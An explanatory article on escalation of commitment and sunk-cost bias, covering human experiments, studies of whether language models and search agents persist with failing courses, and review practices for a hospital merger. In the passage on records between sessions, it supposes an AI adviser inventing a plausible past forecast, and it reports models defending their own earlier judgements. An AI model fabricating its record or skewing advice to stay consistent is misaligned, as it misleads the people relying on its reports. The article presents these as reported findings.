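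*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested the first two on 123 employees of an engineering firm. In the scenario, the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on winning a sale that now seemed lost. Spending the other $40,000 gave a 20 percent chance of recovering everything, so the expected loss from continuing was $80,000, while stopping meant a certain loss of $60,000.

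| | Told the first decision showed good judgement | Told it showed poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision-maker | 21 of 31 continued | 9 of 29 continued |
| New decision-maker | 11 of 28 continued | 15 of 30 continued |

Half of the original decision-makers continued, as did 45 percent of the new ones, so changing the person made little difference on average. Reassurance made the original decision-makers more likely to continue, though it should have made stopping easier. Barton and colleagues suggest keeping the original managers and presenting disappointing results to them bluntly.

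The experiment does not fully support that advice. One version also described the odds as a chance of gain and the other as a chance of loss, so the praise may not have caused the difference in results. Participants only imagined having made the first decision. Other experiments, cited in *Vicarious entrapment*, found that people escalated less when they had no personal responsibility.

Champions have a particular reason to escalate their commitment to a project, because they have argued for it in front of colleagues. Markham found that champions protect weak projects from termination as well as strong ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't show why they do so. A board should expect the merger's keenest supporter to be slow to report that it is failing.

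### Do language models escalate?

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model. After a bad result, the model put $4.65 million of the $20 million into the division it had chosen, slightly less than it put in when a predecessor had chosen the division. When it advised an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, it supported the plan in none of 500 trials.

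When Barkett and colleagues told the model to play an executive who had championed one division for over 20 years, it behaved very differently, giving that division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget even though the division was failing and its rival was growing. But the character also owned stock options tied to the division, feared for his job and had a divorce and college fees to pay for. The study had no version without these pressures, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the championing. The safest lesson is to avoid giving an adviser a persona whose reputation depends on the plan.

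*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) likewise found no sunk-cost effect in an open-weight OpenAI model, whereas past spending raises people's willingness to continue by about 35 percentage points. In these tests, the prompt describes the past investment. An adviser that has worked on a merger for months can see a long record of its own work, which may influence its advice more than a description would.

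Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, came closer to that situation. Their AI agents searched a small set of invented documents for an answer. Some began with a record of ten steps down a dead end, and others with an equally long record of neutral searches. The dead-end record made eight of nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. For seven of the eight, the switching rate dropped by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and they still switched in most attempts. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87 percent of attempts after the neutral record but only 23.5 percent after the dead-end record.

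Xiao and Yu detected no difference when they described the work as the agent's own rather than somebody else's. So the models may simply have continued the course described in the text, rather than defending a past choice as Staw's participants seemed to do. But *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, on moral questions, models defended a position far more often when told it was their own earlier judgement. This effect was much weaker in newer models.

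### Who should review progress

The ward managers should keep running the new unit because they know it best, but the review should be prepared by someone who didn't propose the merger and isn't running the unit. The board should set the review dates in advance, since people running a failing project have little reason to ask for a review.

The reviewer should compare only the remaining costs with the remaining benefits. By this test, persisting with a disappointing plan is not always escalation. Suppose the hospital's board values a successful merger at £3 million, has spent £1.2 million and needs another £0.8 million to finish. If the chance of success has fallen to 30 percent, finishing is worth £0.9 million on average, so the hospital should continue, even though it would not have started a £2 million plan on those odds. It should stop if the chance falls below about 27 percent.

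An AI reviewer needs figures from people who do not run the unit. Durlak and DuPre cite two studies in which staff's own reports of how well they had carried out a programme were related to none of the outcomes, while observers' reports were related to most. The AI also needs the fallback plan in writing. *Hell or High Water* (2025) found that AI agents often failed to find a backup plan even after being told explicitly that their first approach was unavailable, though it did not test the best commercial models of the time.

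Adding an AI reviewer may not improve decisions. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested separate AI controllers that judged whether an agent working on a computer task should continue, recover or give up. The controllers raised the cost without improving the success rate. The hospital should check whether the reviews improve its decisions before relying on them.

### Records that last between sessions

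Many AI systems remember nothing from earlier sessions unless somebody has stored a record. If an adviser is asked in March what it forecast the previous June, it could invent a plausible answer that fits what has happened since. The hospital should therefore keep the original forecasts, the conditions and the fallback plan in a dated file that the adviser can read but not change. It should add each revision as a new entry, with the reason for the change. It should also record the model version, because one model's good record may be weak evidence of how well its replacement will perform.

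The same records can bias the review. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a yes or no in a model's own previous turn shifts its answer to a different question, even when nobody asks it to be consistent. Xiao and Yu's findings suggest that telling the reviewer another adviser wrote the file may not help. It is probably safer to first ask a copy of the AI that has not seen the earlier recommendation whether to continue. The hospital should open the old forecasts and score them only after that copy has answered.

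The fresh copy must still be told what has already failed, or it may suggest it again. A short note on what failed and why is probably better than a copy of the old plan. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tended to repeat a failed command because its exact text was in front of them, and that seeing this text affected them far more than the error message did. A larger model may be less prone to this, but the note takes very little effort to write: "We asked the surgeons to move their operations to the morning. They refused because the anaesthetists start at nine."
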